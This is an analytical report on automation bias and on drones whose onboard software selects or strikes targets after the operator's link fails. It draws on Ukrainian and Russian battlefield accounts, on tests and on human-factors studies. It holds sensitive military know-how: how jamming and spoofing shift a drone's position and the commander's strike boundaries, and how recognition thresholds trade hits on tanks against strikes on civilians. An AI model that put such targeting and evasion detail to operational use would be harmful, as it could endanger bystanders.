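# Automation bias and the delegation of strike decisions to onboard systems when military operators lose communications

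## How remote strikes are decided, and the terms needed to discuss them

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. An operator on the ground watches video from its camera and steers it over a radio, satellite or cable connection. Many small drones are themselves munitions, which carry an explosive charge and fly into their target. If an enemy breaks the connection, often in the last seconds of an attack, the operator can no longer steer the drone. Armed forces have responded by fitting drones with an onboard system, meaning a small computer, a camera and software that can navigate, follow an object or recognise one without the operator.

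People who work with automated equipment tend to rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. They have mostly studied it in people who can see a machine's advice. It is less clear what happens to this tendency when operators lose communications and can no longer see what the machine is reporting. It is also less clear whether relying on a machine to finish a strike can lead to the onboard system, rather than a person, deciding whether the weapon hits a particular object.

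A strike can depend on three signals. The command signal carries the operator's steering to the drone, and the video signal carries the camera's picture back. A satellite-navigation signal, such as GPS, lets the drone compute its position. Jamming drowns out a signal. Spoofing replaces a satellite-navigation signal with a false one, so the drone computes the wrong position. Hills and buildings can also block radio signals. Link loss is the loss of the connection that carries commands and video. A drone can lose this link and still compute its position correctly, or lose satellite navigation while the operator keeps flying it using the video.

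The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, drew on dozens of interviews for its report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukrainian operators said that most missions by small, cheap drones have a 10 to 15 percent chance of success. Interviewees put the rate at 70 to 80 percent when software flies the final approach. These figures come from people who use or sell the equipment, and no controlled trial has tested them. The report's summary, that success is "three to four times more likely", is also lower than most pairings of its numbers would give. Still, even half that gain would explain why armies want the software.

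### One strike, step by step

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an unplanned strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It was written for an air operations centre, but a soldier with a quadcopter faces the same questions. For a small drone, it is easier to speak of finding, identifying, selecting, authorising, steering, hitting and assessing.

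Suppose the crew of a reconnaissance drone reports movement near a tree line. The operator of a strike drone flies it there, using satellite navigation to reach the area, the command signal to steer and the video to search. So far the operator has decided only where to look. In the Air Force's scheme, the finding step produces a potential target that needs further investigation.

Identification depends on the video more than any other step. The operator has to work out what the object is and whose it is, and may need the command signal to circle for a better angle. The doctrine distinguishes levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it is about to do. Automatic target recognition, software that assigns objects in an image to classes such as "tank", helps mainly with the type. A correct label does not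 show whether the crew has abandoned the tank or, in a war where both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks, whose it is. The operator may not do much better, because many small drones send low-resolution analogue video, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, and both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions.

Target selection is the choice of which particular object to strike. If three trucks on a road are all legitimate targets, a person or a machine has to pick one. In a demonstration that CSIS describes, the operator found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square then closed around the truck, and the software took over the flying. This function, called target lock, keeps steering the drone to an object the operator has already chosen. The operator chooses the target from the video and sends the choice by the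 command signal, so target selection requires both to be working at that moment but does not require satellite navigation.

Authorisation may come before or during selection. Staff check the proposed strike against the rules of engagement, the law of war, the list of protected sites and an estimate of the harm to bystanders, and then someone with the authority approves it. According to the doctrine, this can be the longest step. On planned missions, the weapon's operator normally holds the authority to engage, within written orders. On unplanned missions, the control post with the best information and a direct line to the operator should hold that authority, and it may pass it to the crew with criteria for using it. These steps don't require a signal to the drone, though they depend on what the video has shown. Permission can also be given well before the drone arrives. Prior authorisation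 is permission to strike that a commander gives before the link fails, either for a named object or for a class of objects in a set area and time.

After the lock, the software steers using the drone's own camera and needs very little outside input. If the command signal survives, the operator can make small corrections. Signal delay is one reason to hand over the flying even without jamming, because a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres during a delay of two to three seconds. Under the doctrine, an attacker who loses continuous track of the target may need to identify it again, and perhaps find it again. An operator can do this with working video, but nobody can once the link is down. What happens next depends on the lost-link default, the behaviour someone set in advance, such as returning, aborting or searching.

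Engagement is the use of force against the selected target. With a one-way drone, engagement needs no further signal, and the operator's last chance to call it off comes before impact by at least the signal delay. The next step, assessment, is to determine what the weapon hit and with what effect. This requires video up to the moment of impact or a second aircraft overhead.

Identifying and selecting a target therefore depend heavily on the communications link, while steering and impact hardly need it. Software that takes over after a lock only has to steer, because the operator has already judged the target. If it takes over before a lock, it must make that judgment too, though the two flights may look identical from a distance.

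### Autonomy, one function at a time

That difference is hard to express if "autonomous" describes a whole drone. Paul Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* observes that people use the word for the relation between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs, and that they switch between these meanings. A toaster and a land mine both use simple switches and work without human help once someone has set them, so only the task makes the mine a weapon. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped shape American policy on autonomy in weapons, lists the tasks within an engagement, including acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, choosing the specific target, timing the shot and homing in. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute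 (SIPRI), is also organized by function, with separate headings for mobility, targeting and intelligence, among others.

The more familiar terms describe a person's place in a loop. A person is in the loop when the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. A person is on the loop when they watch the machine perform the function and can step in, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene. Scharre keeps these labels because they rank how much freedom a machine has, but he applies them to a stated function. When a drone with a target lock loses its link, for example, the operator is out of the loop for steering but in the loop for target selection.

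Scharre uses two weapons to show why target selection is the function to watch. A homing missile may be impossible to recall after launch and may find its target with its own sensor, but a pilot has chosen the aircraft, or group of aircraft, that it is to hit. The Israeli Harpy, on Scharre's account, flies over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria, and the person who launches it does not know which radars those will be. The seekers in the two weapons may work in much the same way, but the weapons differ in how long and how widely they search and in what the user knows at launch. A third weapon scatters small heat-seeking charges over a group of vehicles. If a pilot aims it at vehicles the pilot has seen, the pilot has selected the targets, as with the missile. If the pilot releases it blindly over the same field, the weapon selects its own targets. Inspecting the hardware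 would not reveal this difference, and the same is true of a drone that has both a target lock and recognition software.

Others would drop the concept of the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that it helped with simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones, and that it offers some comfort about accountability. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI ethics, points out that "loop" can refer to anything from strategic decisions to split-second tasks, and that human involvement can change during a single operation. A failing communications link causes this kind of change. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, makes the sharpest objection. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues that the term falsely implies continuous oversight, which even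 ordinary guided weapons lack. He prefers to speak of the human judgment that authorises force before a weapon is used.

Horowitz is defending a policy he helped to write, but he is right that people exercise much of their control before launch. One of his examples, an uncrewed aircraft with permission to attack enemy bombers on a given mission, also shows a difference from Scharre that the loop labels tend to hide. Horowitz is satisfied because a commander has authorised the force and answers for it, whereas Scharre asks whether a person selected the particular bomber, and nobody did. Under the directive's definition, as Horowitz gives it, the aircraft would be an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Delegation means that the onboard system, not a person, determines whether a particular object is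 struck. The bomber mission fits that description, and so would a small drone that loses its link, searches a wood and dives at the first object its software labels an armoured vehicle.

Delegation can be deliberate, lawful and well informed. The word has a milder sense in the Air Force doctrine, where one commander delegates authority to another person, and a psychological sense in work on automation bias.

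### Ways of relying too much, or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes automation bias as giving a system more responsibility than its design allows for, in severe cases despite contrary evidence. An operator shows this bias by treating every label from the recognition software as settled, even while knowing that it often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. Automation complacency means checking too little because the system has usually worked. For example, an operator who has seen forty correct target locks in a row might not check the next one.

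Automation bias and complacency both lead to errors, which researchers classify by what the machine did. An omission error is missing a problem that the automation did not flag, as when the software gives no warning of people beside a truck and the operator fails to notice them. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the software labels a combine harvester as a rocket launcher and the operator locks on to it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) instead attributes both kinds of error to automation bias, and treats bias and complacency as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part.

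People also err in the opposite direction. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. For example, the software correctly marks an apparent tank as an inflatable decoy, but the operator distrusts the software because it made a mistake earlier, and attacks the decoy anyway. Slides published by the National Academies in the United States (2021) describe both failures, trusting automation more than one should and ignoring it or switching it off. They also distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and report that the correlation between the two is often low. A strike depends on the operator's behaviour, and an operator who says that the software is unreliable may still lock on to whatever it marks.

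These errors differ from delegation. An operator who accepts a wrong label without checking it still makes the strike decision, though badly. A commander who launches a weapon that searches for targets has delegated that decision, even though he may have tested the weapon carefully and be free of automation bias. Anyone who claims that automation bias leads to delegation has to show how.

### Where bias can act when nobody is watching

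Automation bias, as psychologists describe it, requires a person who can accept or question a machine's output. After link loss, the operator receives no picture or label and could not act on either, so there is nobody the bias could affect during the remaining seconds or minutes of flight. The psychology of automation would have little relevance if the subject were only that interval.

The drone's actions after it loses its link depend on earlier choices, and people's later beliefs about those actions shape the next mission. Commanders can rely too heavily on automation when they authorise the mission, operators while the link is weak but still working, and reviewers when they assess the result.

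At authorisation the commander decides whether the drone may carry on without its operator, against what, where and for how long. SIPRI (2020) describes a general concern that autonomy increases the distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. The commander has no image of the object to compare with the software's label and can rely only on the software's reputation for accuracy, which may come from easier conditions. CSIS reports that recognition software performs well in controlled settings but loses precision in the complexity of real war. Applying the laboratory findings on automation bias to this decision takes some care, because permitting strikes on a class of objects in advance is a different judgment from accepting one piece of advice on a screen. The commander is over-relying on the software if the permission goes further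 than its accuracy in those conditions justifies, but the cause may be something other than automation bias, such as optimism about a new weapon or pressure from superiors.

A weak link is closer to the conditions psychologists have studied. The picture breaks up and arrives late, the signal-quality reading falls, and the operator has to lock on soon or lose the drone. Flying, searching and watching for interference compete for attention, and the 2010 review found complacency under this condition, when manual tasks compete with the automated one. A label or a steady red square is then the easiest thing on the screen to believe. Some deference is reasonable, though, because the onboard software works from the camera's original image while the operator sees what is left of it after transmission, so the software may have the better view. Whether an operator who follows the software is biased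 or sensible depends on how accurate it is in such conditions, so a recording of the operator's behaviour cannot settle the question.

The review after a strike is the easiest step to overlook. A drone that struck after link loss sent back no picture of the impact. Unless a second aircraft was watching, the reviewers have only the last frames before the break, the class of object the drone was sent to attack, and the fact that it did not come back, which is true of a one-way drone whether it hits or misses. A unit that records "tank destroyed" on that basis has used the software's label as evidence that the label was right. The assessment step in doctrine guards against this by sending sensors to collect information on the engagement, but sensors are scarce and may not be assigned to a cheap drone's target. This risk is inferred from the sequence of steps, which doesn't show how often units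 keep records this way. If they do, mistakes that nobody saw are left out of the count, and the next commander who decides how far the drone may go alone will see a success rate that is too high.

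## What a drone does when its link or satellite navigation fails

A drone that loses its link to its operator switches to its default lost-link procedure, which it can follow only as far as its remaining sensors allow. How much is left to the software depends largely on how and when the link failed.

### How drones lose the link

Jamming devices are everywhere along the front in Ukraine. In a November 2025 Reuters story, Pavlov and Hunder reported that interference had brought down countless drones from both armies before they reached their targets. Distance and bad weather also weaken radio signals. According to *Future Force*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, radio control is practical to about 110 miles for drones without a satellite connection. Crews may even want to fly without a link, because maintaining one can reveal a drone that is trying to enter defended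 airspace undetected.

Sometimes the attack itself breaks the connection. A diving drone can drop too low for the operator's radio to reach it. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone that communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal, can lose the satellite in a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre, according to Business Insider interviews relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that crews often lose the signal before impact, partly because of jamming and partly because of how the drones are built.

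A dive breaks the link after the operator has found the target, but jamming can break it much earlier. In 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that Russian forces had made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch by putting their jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A target lock does not help if the link fails before the operator has found a target, and the mission can then succeed only if the software finds one itself.

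Armies can also control drones by cable. The Institute, an American research organisation, reports that both sides had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that send commands and video through an optical fibre. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so the operator keeps the video and the controls until impact unless the fibre breaks or runs out.

Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming because the receiver still gives a position. If a false signal places the drone 300 metres east of its true position, the autopilot flies west to correct, and the drone arrives 300 metres west of the point the operator entered. An operator with working video can see that the road is in the wrong place and steer by eye, but after link loss nobody sees the error. Spoofing also moves any boundary that a commander has set in coordinates. If he permits strikes inside a box one kilometre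 wide, the drone may apply that permission to a different box, which could contain a village. Spoofing does not affect a target lock that is already running.

### What each default means for people near the target

Returning to the launch site is the safest lost-link default for people near the target, because the drone does not explode there. But an armed drone that returns puts its own crew at risk. Returning also requires navigation, so a drone with a false position will fly to the wrong place. This default suits a reconnaissance drone or a reusable bomber better than a munition built for one flight.

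A loitering drone circles in case the signal returns. This keeps an armed aircraft over the people below, and when the drone's battery runs low, it must do something else or crash. If the link returns after several minutes, the operator needs to look again, because soldiers who were beside a truck may have left and a family car may have pulled up.

Aborting ends the attack, for example by destroying the drone in the air, though fragments still fall on whoever is below. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, chose this default for its Blaze interceptor, a drone that attacks other drones. Blaze uses radar and computer vision to acquire and intercept its target, and a person confirms the engagement. According to UNIAN, it destroys itself if the link breaks. The company's chief executive said that autonomy matters to small armies because it lets a few soldiers do more. Blaze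 shows that a maker can automate nearly the whole interception and still require a working link to the operator to complete it.

If the default is to continue, the drone flies on to the object the operator locked or the coordinates they entered. Little is likely to change in the last ten seconds before it reaches a locked object, but after a twenty-minute flight to coordinates it will strike the place whether or not the target is still there. In both cases nobody can call off the attack if a bystander walks into view.

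A drone set to search looks for an object that fits a stored description. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert described a system in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself if contact is lost. He did not expect operators to disappear even in the medium term. If a drone had to fly 200 kilometres alone, he said, an error could make it a threat to civilians or friendly troops. The safety of people in the search area depends on the software's accuracy, how tightly the commander has drawn the area, and whether the drone can still locate that area.

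Designers can combine these settings, for instance by having a drone circle for two minutes and then return. Outsiders seldom learn which setting a crew has chosen. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, Watts and Bode catalogued munitions that can wait in the air before attacking, and found that public information about the weapons' autonomy was vague and at times contradictory. They cautioned that a weapon's technical capabilities do not show which rules of engagement soldiers follow when using it.

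### Matching the camera's picture to a map

A drone without satellite navigation can work out its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones scan roads, rivers and the shape of the land and match them against images loaded before the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. This method doesn't use satellite navigation signals, so spoofing them doesn't affect it.

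The crew has chosen the destination and supplied the map, and the software determines where the drone is. If the target is a fuel depot that a person selected beforehand, that is almost the whole attack. Irina Terekh, whom UNN names as chief executive of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, said that her company compares the view with a map to make the final correction, and that a human should still make the final decision. If the target is a vehicle, map matching gets the drone only to the area where the vehicle was last seen.

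Matching the camera's view to a stored image can fail when snow covers the roads, shelling has flattened a village, or one ploughed field looks much like the next. The failure is harmful when the software accepts a wrong match, because the drone then continues with a false position. Successful spoofing has a similar effect, but it requires an enemy to send a signal.

### Following an object the operator has chosen

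With a target lock, the software stores an image of the chosen object and looks for it in each new picture, so it can follow the object even if it moves.

The operator has already chosen the object to strike, and the software only tracks where it is. Tracking is easy while the view is clear. If smoke, trees or another vehicle blocks the view, the software can find the object again only by looking for a close match. In a column of similar trucks, the closest match may be the wrong truck, and no person can check it once the link is lost.

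The Institute for the Study of War describes footage published in late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian munition with machine vision, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The footage does not show why it swerved. Other reports from that winter also described faults in the Lancet's lock. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing drones with machine vision for almost two years reported similar trouble with moving targets.

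A lock can also leave part of the choice of target to the software. Pavlov and Hunder interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, whose system stores learned images of cars, motorcycles and other vehicles. He said that if he sets the aiming point two to three kilometres from a car during the approach, the system "will already adjust to it". It isn't clear whether he meant the distance from the drone to the car or from the mark to the car. If there is one car on the road, the software only corrects an imprecise mark, but if there are four, it may determine which one the drone hits, even though the pilot has done the same thing and may feel that he chose the target.

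### Recognising and ranking objects

Automatic target recognition does not need a mark. According to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press, the software identifies military equipment from visual patterns it has learned, distinguishes between types, and places a tracking marker on an object once it recognises a valid target. Some systems also rank what they find. A person sets the classes of object, the area and the order of priority beforehand, and the software determines which objects belong to those classes and which comes first. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares the camera's image with examples loaded earlier and has none of an operator's understanding of the situation.

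Ranking adds another problem because some object always ranks first, even if the camera sees three tractors and no tanks. The drone attacks the top-ranked tractor unless someone has set a minimum score and the tractor scores below it. A higher minimum spares more tractors but also makes the drone fly past more tanks, so a unit that keeps losing drones this way has a reason to lower it.

Sources disagree about how well the software handles decoys and camouflage. CSIS reports that it can counter those that deceive the human eye, and the Ukrainian ministry says it uses shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from copies. Both claims rest on evidence from people who build, buy or use the systems. The Institute for the Study of War noted that footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. Russian units have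 also begun painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts say may confuse software trained on ordinary shapes and camouflage. CSIS adds that developers have to keep supplying new battlefield images as the enemy adapts, so an accuracy figure may be out of date within months.

A drone that attacks an inflatable tank wastes a munition. Failing to recognize a striped vehicle may do no harm, but a searching drone will then keep looking, and the next object that matches its target description could belong to a civilian.

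### How often a flagged object is a valid target

The chance that a flagged object is a valid target depends on both the software's accuracy and the share of valid targets among the objects it sees. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software flags 90 percent of valid targets and 5 percent of all other objects. Its camera passes over 1,000 objects on the roads behind a front, and 50 of them are valid targets. The software flags 45 of those 50 and 47 or 48 of the other 950. About 49 percent of the flagged objects are valid, so a drone that struck all of them would be wrong slightly more often than right.

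Now let half of the 1,000 objects be valid, as they might be in a vehicle park close to the front. The same software flags 450 valid targets and 25 other objects, and 95 percent of the flagged objects are valid. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are valid, *h* the share of valid objects the software flags, and *f* the share of other objects it flags, then the proportion of flagged objects that are valid is

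*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Software that "finds 90 percent of targets" has an *h* of 90 percent, but the share of its strikes that are correct also depends on *p* and *f*. A commander who hears the figure might easily take it to mean that nine strikes in ten will be correct. A trial on a range with a few tanks and little else will produce an impressive result that does not carry over to a busy road.

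The result in this example is worse for a drone that searches until it finds something. Suppose the enemy has left and the area holds only 20 objects, none of them valid targets. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 60 objects it is about 95 percent. Any strike there would be a mistake, and the chance of one grows the longer the drone searches. Real errors are seldom independent, since software that mistakes one model of tractor for an armoured vehicle will probably do so again with the next one. The chance could therefore be lower or much higher, depending on whether the local tractors are models that the software misidentifies.

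Making the software more cautious raises the proportion of correct flags, but the drone misses more valid targets. If a stricter setting flags only 70 percent of valid targets and 1 percent of other objects, then on the road with 1 valid object in 20, the proportion of correct flags rises from 49 to about 79 percent, and the drone misses three valid targets in ten instead of one. Decoys lower the proportion of correct flags because they are designed to be flagged. If there are ten tanks and ten inflatable copies, and the software flags nine of the tanks and five of the copies, half of the objects are valid but only 64 percent of the flagged ones are, compared with 95 percent in the vehicle park.

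### What armed forces have fielded and tested

The evidence of use is strongest for target lock. Pavlov and Hunder reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, and that Russia used the technology too. Mex said that without target lock he could not have hit "what appeared to be a Russian tank" 20 kilometres away. But these drones are a small share of the whole fleet. CSIS counted 10,000 drones with AI functions that Ukraine began buying in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year.

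The defence ministry's account of June 2026 covers drones that attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting. It recognises an object, marks it and steers the dive. This goes well beyond a target lock, because the software finds the object itself. The account does not mention a person confirming the marked object before the dive.

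Whether this amounts to delegation depends on that missing step. The Ukrainian government says that a human must make any decision to strike, and Zhluktenko told Business Insider that all systems on the battlefield still have a human in the loop to a large extent. Both statements could be accurate if an operator watches by satellite and can stop the drone. They could also be accurate in a looser sense if a commander has authorised strikes on military vehicles in that square and regards this as the human decision. In that case, the onboard system would determine which vehicle the drone hits after the link is lost.

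The division of work between operator and software is clearer in other Ukrainian projects. The ministry says the operator of a LITAVR drone controls only its speed during the last phase, while the guidance system identifies the target and steers to it. The ministry has also announced an interceptor with 95 percent of its attack sequence automated. Its operator chooses the target and gives the command to strike, and the software identifies, follows and intercepts the enemy drone. The remaining 5 percent includes target selection, so the percentage of automated steps is a poor guide to who makes the decision.

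In the "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in trucks parked near Russian air bases, and operators flew them remotely at long-range bombers. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, developers had trained the onboard systems on images of the bombers to recognise the best points to hit, and the systems switched on if the signal lagged or failed. UNIAN reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost the signal, continued along a planned route and detonated when they detected a target. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft. Neither outlet reports how many drones finished without an operator.

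Spiderweb is a favourable case for software that acts alone. Parked bombers are large and stationary, and few other objects look like them. Most of the large objects on a bomber base's parking area are legitimate targets, so *p* from the worked example was high. It is much lower on a road used by both armies and local residents, so success at an airfield is weak evidence that such software would succeed on a road.

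The Institute for the Study of War relayed a May 2025 report of Russian drones flying in groups of two to six. The drones reportedly detect, classify and select targets themselves and need no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in what the Institute describes as test configurations. If the report is right, strike decisions have been delegated to drones in combat, but it rests on the observations of the opposing side. According to UNN, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, gave another reason for using AI elements in Russian strike drones, which is that they can make the drones harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to detect. A drone that sends no signal also has no link to jam, so no operator can intervene.

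In January 2026, a single operator at Camp Blanding in Florida directed three drones with live warheads against three targets, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Software from Auterion, which announced the test, handled navigation, formation and the final approach. Defense and Munitions reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. The operator therefore had three times as much to watch as with a single drone.

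In early 2026 the Swedish software company Scaleout and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors let a drone's software choose the target as well. People set the mission and its priorities. The drone then searched an area, detected several types of object, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

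Published accounts of the link in that test differ. Tom's Hardware, under a headline that includes "zero external comms", reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication, with a pilot as a failsafe. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a pilot stood by and that the connection stayed up throughout. Scaleout's own web page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, claims autonomy "without reliance on external processing or continuous radio links", which describes what the drone needs but not whether a link was live during the flight. The accounts are compatible if the link was up and the software did not use it, which is also the natural way to run a live-fire test safely.

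The test shows that software on a small drone can find, rank and strike an object on a prepared range. It gives no error rate and apparently did not expose the drone to a severed link, so it is not proof of what happens after link loss. Tom's Hardware describes a later Scaleout demonstration in which the team first degraded a connection and then cut it, but the equipment at the other end was a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer kept detecting objects offline and sent its records when the connection returned, so people could at least check them afterwards.

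### Hit rates, and how much autonomy there is

The summary of the CSIS report gives success rates of 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20 percent without. CSIS also reports that a unit can often destroy a target with one or two drones where it used to need eight or nine, which allows a rough check on those rates. If each attempt is independent, the expected number of drones per hit is one divided by the success rate. Eight or nine drones then imply a rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, and a 70 to 80 percent rate implies between 1.2 and 1.5 drones. The two sets of figures agree, but they come from the same body of interviews, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

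"Success" is loosely defined in these figures. According to CSIS, such strikes are not very precise, and Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" instead of at an exact point. This hardly matters for a truck alone on a track, but it matters a good deal for one outside a shop. The rate also measures whether the drone arrived, so it can include strikes on objects that should not have been attacked.

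It is also unclear which flights the interviewees counted. The manufacturer who spoke of trouble with moving targets said that guidance usually works on fixed-wing drones, but that units struggle to get quadcopters with machine vision close enough to a target to use it. Suppose that half of the drones get close enough to lock on and three quarters of those hit. The hit rate is then 75 percent for drones that locked on and about 38 percent for all that took off. The second rate is the fair one to compare with the rate for ordinary drones. CSIS names both jamming and unskilled piloting as causes of the low baseline, so the gain should be largest for new pilots in heavily jammed areas and smallest for experts with a clear signal.

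Reports also conflict on the range at which the software recognises targets. CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. The manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The gap may come partly from different aircraft and cameras, and partly from a company describing its best product while a developer describes typical performance.

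The two research institutes largely agree on how much autonomy the drones have. CSIS found in 2025 that the systems in use automated particular functions, such as recognition or the final approach, and typically did not find, select and attack a target on their own. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale, and one developer it cited called the technology "raw". The two assessments are not entirely independent, because the Institute cites the CSIS report.

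Those findings are more than a year old, and the newer accounts, mostly from ministries, companies and soldiers, still describe mainly partial autonomy. Business Insider's reporting, as relayed by UNIAN, found that operators appear to choose the targets in most Ukrainian systems, while the software handles recognition, tracking, navigation or the final approach. The clearest sign of progress toward fuller autonomy since those findings is the June 2026 account of drones that take over targeting inside a map square. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, expects robots to carry out "practically autonomous" operations in combat within 12 months. He sells such systems, as did the Ukrainian manufacturer who in 2024 blamed weak guidance algorithms for slow progress.

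## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

In most systems now in use, a person still chooses the target or can reject what the software has marked, at least while the communications link works. This safeguard works only if the person checks the software. An operator can compare the software's label with the picture and watch whether the red square marking the target stays on the same truck, or can accept the label and the tracking and concentrate on flying. Psychologists have studied this choice for more than thirty years, mostly with students and pilots in flight simulators, and they agree more about what people do than about why.

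### What a check costs

Checking takes attention, and an operator's attention is limited. Someone reading the battery level is not studying the outline of a vehicle at that moment. If comparing a label with the picture takes three seconds, the operator has three fewer seconds for steering, searching or talking to the crew of the reconnaissance drone.

Checking the software usually brings the operator no visible benefit, because a check changes nothing when the software is right. An operator who has checked thirty target locks and found them all correct has used a minute and a half of scarce attention without altering a strike. It is natural to check less often after that, and later only when something looks odd. But a wrong label appears in the same box and lettering as a right one, so an operator who is no longer looking closely is unlikely to notice it.

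Checking less also lets errors go unnoticed, which makes further checks seem even less worthwhile. The operator follows the scene less closely and gets less practice at judging it, so later checks take longer and catch fewer errors. This can happen even to a diligent operator who doesn't think very highly of the machine.

### Steady automation and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For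 others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The constant conditions included one in which reliability stayed low, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people keep checking automation with varying reliability because they never settle on an opinion of it.

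When participants had only the system to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. In this experiment, people neglected the automation only when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for a drone pilot on a final approach. The results come from half-hour sessions, so they apply less well to crews on long surveillance flights, who may have little else to do but must keep watching for many hours.

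These results do not by themselves show that operators become overconfident in the machine, because a computer program with no attitudes can produce the same pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes such a program, built as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The program reproduced the basic complacency effect, the influence of variable reliability and task complexity, and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

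The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that experts as well as beginners become complacent when using automation, and concluded that simple practice does not remove this complacency.

### Errors that come with the aid

The 1993 experiments compared one kind of automation with another, but to find out whether an aid causes errors, researchers also need people who do the same job without it. Skitka made that comparison with 80 students in *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and followed their position on a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

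Over eight trials, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students in the aided group that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

On the six events that the aid did not announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18. These misses are omission errors, and the comparison is unusually well controlled because both groups faced the same events with the same instruments. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but a mean of 2.44 misses implies about 59.) The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, although a glance at an instrument would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student made none of these commission errors, and 46 percent made five or six.

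Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong, a net gain of 5. Per event, a correct prompt added about 0.13 of a correct response and an error by the aid removed about 0.5. If those rates held, the benefit would vanish for an aid that was wrong about one time in five. They might not hold, since people may check a less reliable machine more often. This calculation also counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for gauges but not for strikes.

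The same pattern of better performance on average, but worse performance when the machine errs, recurs well beyond the cockpit. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, that most research finds better performance with computer support, but that the new errors this support introduces often go unrecognised. Average performance correctly shows that the aid works, but it does not show that users have become worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

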